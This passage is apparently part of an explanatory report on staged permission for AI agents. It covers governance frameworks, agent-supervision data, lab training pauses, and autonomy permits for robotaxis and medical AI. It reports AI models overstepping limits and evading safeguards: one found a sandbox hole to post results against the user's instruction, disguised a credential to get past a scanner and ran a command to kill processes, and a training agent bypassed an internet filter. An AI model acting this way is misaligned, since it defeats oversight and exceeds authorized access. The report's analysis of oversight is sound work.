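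The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) has the most detailed procedure. It requires a written authorization for each use of an agent in a particular workflow, which sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. The organization using the agent names the people responsible, tests that it can pause the agent, and sets "promotion gates", the evidence needed before the agent gets more authority. The agent needs a new authorization when it gets new tools, when its scope or context changes, or after an incident. Each organization chooses its own thresholds, but must do so at the design stage, before it has seen any results, so that it can't choose a pass mark the agent has already met.

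The Forum also wants a person to review every update before the agent applies it. Taken literally, this would rule out most self-updating agents. Such review makes sense for updates that affect payments, but checking thousands of language preferences would only tire the reviewers.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
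|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and resolves problems that the agent can't |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the logs and can only switch the agent off |

Their main argument is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still ask before every step. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their levels to describe how much freedom an agent has. But the levels describe how a user works with an agent on one task, and they have no close equivalent to sampled review, in which staff check some finished work and use the results to adjust the agent's permission.

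Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates setting the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse when the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment changed, though a minor update could get a faster renewal. Requiring renewal after a change is the right principle, but an agent that rewrites its prompts every night would need 365 renewals a year. An outside body could more realistically certify the limits on what the agent may change, and leave the operator to approve each version.

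They suggest measuring an agent's level by first running it on test tasks without help, then adding human involvement until it reaches a pass mark, T, which they leave unspecified. The result shows how much help the agent needs to do the job. The shop also needs to know how bad the agent's worst mistake would be, which this test doesn't measure.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act within set policies. It calls for "demonstrated reliability" before each move up but doesn't define it numerically. Its example of an agent that answers customers' emails is an illustration, not a trial.

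Leaving numerical thresholds out of a scheme is reasonable because the tolerable error rate depends on the action, but two operators can then follow the same scheme and require very different evidence. Operators should therefore write down their threshold and the reason for it, so that someone else can challenge it.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on how people grant autonomy to agents. It covers both users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. The data run from late 2025 to early 2026.

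Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user switches on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

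Anthropic believes that experienced users still supervise, but by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and stresses that these users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. The data fit either view. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent, so interruptions might rise just because the approval requests have gone. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many errors users missed.

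Two other findings are more worrying for operators of self-updating agents. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest turns nearly doubled, rising smoothly across model releases from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust in the tool may be one cause. If so, people are carrying their trust from one version to the next, even though the shop's rules would require new evidence. People also seem to supervise less when the work is harder. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones.

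The study also supports granting permission by action class. Only 0.8% of the tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so a business that required approval only for those would interrupt its staff for fewer than one action in a hundred. The figure is an estimate, because Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and couldn't see everything its customers' systems did afterwards. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can often reverse a change, so a refund agent would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions.

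### When approval becomes a habit

Having a clerk approve each action protects the shop only if the clerk reads what the agent proposes. Feng and colleagues point out that if a user will approve an action with a click, an agent that has to ask may be about as risky as one that doesn't.

Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show that people approve without reading, because a careful reader would approve just as many if 93% of the requests were harmless. A better test is whether people refuse the requests they should refuse. The World Economic Forum recommends exercises using cases with known answers, and rotating approvers.

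The shop could mix 20 invented false claims into its clerks' work each week. If a clerk stops 16 of them, *d* in the earlier formula is 80%. If the clerk stops only four, *d* is 20%, and each review of a large claim saves $4.60 instead of $18.40. A low *d* also weakens the evidence for promoting the agent. If clerks notice only one material error in five, 3,000 decisions without a reported error rule out only error rates above about 0.5%.

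People should pay more attention to approval requests if they get fewer of them. Cursor lets routine commands run under fixed rules or in an isolated environment, and a classifier checks most of the rest. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and gives the agent the reason, and the agent can often find a safer way to do the job. Only about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption. These figures come from Cursor and don't show how many harmful actions the classifier allowed. Explaining each block also creates a risk, because the agent may keep trying until it gets past the classifier instead of finding a safer method.

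### An OpenAI model that lost its access and regained it

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model designed to work unattended for very long periods. While staff were using it in a limited, monitored trial, it began doing things that earlier tests hadn't caught.

In one case, the user told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which called for a public submission on GitHub. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it off the public internet. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then posted the results. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential and wrote openly that it was doing so to get past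 the scanner.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then resumed limited internal access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

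This is a good example of taking autonomy away and then returning part of it, but the evidence for returning it was thin. OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays or the share of bad actions caught. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on its machine. The command did nothing only because it timed out.

The case also shows a weakness in granting permission by action class, because an agent can combine acceptable steps into an unacceptable sequence. If the refund agent has separate permissions to email customers and to pay small refunds, it could advise a customer to split a $200 claim into five smaller ones and pay them all without breaking a rule. Clerks who sample its work should therefore read whole cases, including earlier claims by the same customer.

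### Training pauses in August and September

Laboratories also had to reduce the autonomy of models still in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, attributes the company's first pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

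OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Meanwhile, it strengthened the isolation around code that models write, cut models off from the internet, tested its security continuously, and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that many Astra and cyber-related projects stayed paused until they could meet a tougher security standard.

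According to OpenAI, the largest run was to wait until smaller training runs had produced "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the models behave as intended and respond to human oversight. The company restarted the run on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

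Anthropic paused some of its work more narrowly the same month. In July it had disclosed that its models broke into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated August 31, reports that it halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Pausing only the higher-risk environments is similar to moving one action class down and leaving the others alone.

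OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run got past a filter on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

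OpenAI has said that it will resume training when it is confident that it has additional safeguards in place, and no restart had been reported by early October. Like the August condition, "more evidence of alignment", this one has no threshold that an outsider could check. OpenAI met the August condition ten days after announcing it, and the next incident came a little over three weeks after the restart. OpenAI may have restarted too soon, or stricter monitoring may have found a problem that the company would once have missed. Without a stated test, outsiders can't tell which.

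## Staged permission in driverless cars and medicine

OpenAI decided for itself when to restart its training runs, but a company that wants to run driverless taxis in California, or sell software that diagnoses patients without a doctor, needs a regulator's approval first. Regulators in both fields have years of experience with granting autonomy in steps, and both fields also show what happens when a company loses that autonomy.

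### California's three permits

A driverless car needs a series of permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The current rules date from April 28, 2026, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the order:

| Permit | Who is in control | Test miles required before the next step |
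|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | The software, with a trained person ready to take over | 50,000 |
| Testing without a driver | The software alone | 50,000 |
| Deployment | The software alone, serving the public | None |

Vehicles over 10,000 pounds need 500,000 miles at each testing step. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to assess it. The state's utilities commission also regulates companies that carry passengers. In 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had to seek the commission's approval of an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, according to a letter from CPUC (2026).

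Most companies are still at the first step. According to a California Assembly paper, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver and six have a permit to test without one.

Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence by itself that a car is safe. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where it operates have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 39% chance. The requirement keeps out companies with almost no experience, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case to judge whether the car is safe.

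A permit also covers only certain uses. Covington reports that seven kinds of change require a modified permit, including a new level of automation and new days of operation, and that a modification brings further mileage and safety-case requirements.

The 2026 rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or driving in bad weather without suspending the whole service. Local emergency officials can also order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The equivalent for the refund agent would be an outside body that could lower its payment limit or ban one kind of refund while leaving its other permissions in place.

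### Waymo's expansion and crash record

Waymo adds its own steps. In July 2026 it announced driverless rides in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, at first only for employees. In Houston it opened to people on a waiting list in February and to everyone in August, according to Waymo's blog. When it began using a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, it put a specialist back in the car, even though the same generation of software was already driving other models without one. This is a good precedent for restoring human supervision when an agent gets a new model or tool.

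By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
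| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals come from a Poisson calculation, a standard method for counts of rare events, which uses the number of crashes implied by Waymo's figures and assumes the human rates are exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because Waymo had only about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

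The human crash rates come from police reports and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and counts its crashes regardless of fault. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

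Waymo's staff do this analysis, although they use peer-reviewed methods and publish the data. Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large benefit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below human drivers'. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common overall, close to Waymo's own figure.

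Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Waymo took part in that comparison too, but insurers have little reason to understate claims.

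The number of crashes can rise even when the crash rate is low. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, while the rate per mile fell. The refund agent could likewise become more accurate and still cost the shop more if it handled more claims.

### One record for many versions

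Waymo's figures combine every version of its software. In an earlier edition of the same analysis, Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for reliable statistics, and that recent miles carry more weight because the fleet has grown. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, testing each candidate against acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle, its driving and its operations.

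This is a reasonable answer to Waymo's question of how its service has affected road safety so far, but it is much weaker evidence about the latest version. Waymo drove about 51 million of its 271 million miles between April and June 2026. If a release had doubled the rate of injury crashes for that entire quarter, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%, and a reader of the headline figure could easily have missed the change.

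Waymo could find such a change by looking at the quarter separately, since it would mean about 68 injury crashes instead of 34. But a doubling of serious-injury crashes would probably go unnoticed, because at Waymo's usual rate a quarter of that size would produce about one or none.

Deaths are even rarer. Waymo's total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths over those miles and a car that doesn't change. In the earlier edition, Waymo said it still had too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

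### Losing permission for freeways

Waymo's record also covers mainly non-freeway driving. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo began carrying the public on them only in November 2025. In spring 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

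A recall of this kind usually means sending the cars new software. Waymo had already recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed stopped school buses. New software can repair a fleet quickly, but the repair can be wrong. Freeway rides resumed in July, and on November 5 three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

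On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel, and its taxis still run on surface streets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company also suspended freeway rides in its other US markets, where the California order doesn't apply.

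The DMV moved freeway driving back to an earlier stage and left the rest of the service running, much as the shop would do with a failing action class. It acted even though nobody was hurt in the Burlingame incident, and it took the November incidents as proof that the summer's repair hadn't worked. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The DMV hasn't published a number for how reliably they must do so, but at least an outside agency will decide whether they do.

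### Cruise and the second movement

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had a much worse failure. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Then it drove forward with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

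The car moved because its software had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions so that they wouldn't block traffic. The car was in a safe state when it first stopped, but it left that state for one that its designers had expected to be safer. Similarly, if the refund agent's harness responded to every fault by finishing the current claim, the agent could pay a thief after it had already stopped.

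Cruise showed the DMV a video of the crash the next day. The DMV said the video ended at the first stop and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full recording. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but connection problems had sometimes interfered. Staff who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it and had relied on the video to reveal it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but found no evidence that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

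On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver. It cited the danger to the public and said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise could still test with drivers. It soon stopped driverless operations across the country, then recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November.

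The penalties cost Cruise much less than the lost business. It paid $112,500 to the state utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, after sending the regulator crash reports that omitted the dragging. In an agreement with federal prosecutors, it also admitted submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. By 2024 Cruise was driving again with people at the wheel, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

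Before the crash, Cruise had published favourable comparisons with human drivers based on its first million driverless miles. Those miles were driven on successive software releases, as Waymo's are, and were far too few to measure severe harm. At the human rate in Waymo's current analysis, a million miles would produce only about 0.2 crashes with a serious injury. The comparisons were based on collision counts, so they could not show how the car would behave after a collision.

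The DMV depended on Cruise for evidence, and the dispute over the video made the company's later assurances harder to accept. An operator investigating an agent should therefore report what the agent did after its first stop as carefully as what it did before, and give investigators the complete log. For the shop, that might mean telling its payment company about every refund sent after a stop order, however small.

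### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Doctronic, which built the system, got permission through a state program that can relax some rules while a company tests a product. When a patient asks to renew a drug that a doctor has already prescribed, the system checks the patient's medication history, asks questions, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

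The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions. It excludes pain medication, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and injections. Human doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the system can renew drugs in that class on its own. Permission to renew blood pressure drugs therefore doesn't extend to antidepressants.

The strength of this evidence depends on what the doctors find and how many disagreements the state will accept. If they find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the rule of three excludes only error rates above about 1.2%. A system that made a serious error in 1% of renewals would have an 8% chance of a clean record. A 1% error rate may be tolerable for an allergy tablet, but it is high for a blood thinner.

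Doctronic told regulators that its system's treatment plans agreed with those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. But diagnosing a new sore throat, for example, is a different task from renewing a prescription, when the patient may need a blood test, a lower dose or no drug at all. The figure therefore can't replace results from the renewals themselves, such as how often doctors overruled the system and how many patients later had a harmful reaction. Utah's announcement of the pilot contained no such results.

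John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned that AI used without doctors' input poses serious risks to patients and doctors. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the pilot a dangerous step and urged the FDA to intervene. Both have a point, since a renewal is sometimes the only time a doctor notices that a patient's condition has changed. But patients who can't renew in time may stop taking a drug they need. The pilot could show which risk is larger, but only if Utah also tracks patients who renew in the usual way.

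Permission builds up separately for each drug class, so unless the state restarts the count after significant updates, a new model could be allowed to renew drugs for which doctors had reviewed only the old model's renewals.

### A diagnosis without a doctor

The FDA had already let software make one kind of diagnosis on its own. In April 2018 it authorized IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, and no doctor has to interpret the images.

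The trial behind the authorization enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The company froze the software before the trial began. Researchers compared the software's results with an independent reading centre's judgments of more detailed images of the same eyes. Among 819 patients with complete results, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The targets were 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for detection ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be slightly below the 85% target.

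In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would find about 174 of them and miss 26. It would also send about 74 people to a specialist unnecessarily. By comparison, eye doctors in earlier studies who examined patients directly sometimes missed more than half of the cases that detailed photographs revealed. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, led the trial, but the fixed software, the targets set in advance and the outside graders make the result more convincing.

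Letting the software act alone can also get more patients tested, a benefit that accuracy figures don't capture. In a later randomized trial of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the software's test at their usual clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. Having a person review each image might have improved accuracy slightly but would have delayed the result.

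The manufacturer has to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days. It must also have a protocol for deciding which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and so need new clearance or an authorized change control plan. A missed diagnosis is harder to catch through reporting than a camera fault, because the patient goes home reassured and may not learn of the mistake for a year or more. A clinic can look for these errors by having specialists examine a random sample of patients the software cleared.

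### Applying this to an agent that updates itself

The clearest lesson from these cases is to grant permission for a bounded task. The retinal software can't decide to treat a patient, and Utah's system can't prescribe a new drug. Issuing small refunds to the original card is a similarly bounded task, but an agent that invents its own skills can go beyond the task it earned permission for unless the harness stops it.

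Regulators in these fields can also compare the software with people. Police have recorded crashes for decades, and researchers have measured how often eye doctors miss disease. Few shops know how often their clerks make mistakes, but a shop could find out by having two other clerks separately re-decide 500 old claims without seeing the original results. If clerks wrongly paid 2% of claims, an agent that wrongly paid 1% would look like an improvement, although the shop would still have to compare the clerks' worst errors with the agent's.

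Mandatory reporting is harder to copy. Robotaxi companies must report crashes to the federal government, whereas the operator of an ordinary refund agent usually has no comparable duty. But IIHS points out that robotaxi companies don't have to disclose their mileage. Only Waymo does so voluntarily, so researchers can't calculate crash rates for its competitors. If agent operators had to report serious errors, they would also need to report how many decisions their agents had made.

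The biggest difference is the speed of updates, since no regulator could review a new version every night the way the FDA reviews a device. The shop can instead follow Waymo, which uses a fixed process to evaluate each version before release and the combined record to check whether that process works.

Suppose the shop puts 60 updates through the same tests and canary release, and none later causes serious harm. By the rule of three, the chance that the next one will is probably below 5%, provided the process stays the same and the next update resembles the earlier ones. With nightly updates, the shop could build that record in two months, but each version would be in use for only a day, which is too short for most harm to appear. With monthly updates, it would take five years, and each version would handle about 60,000 requests.
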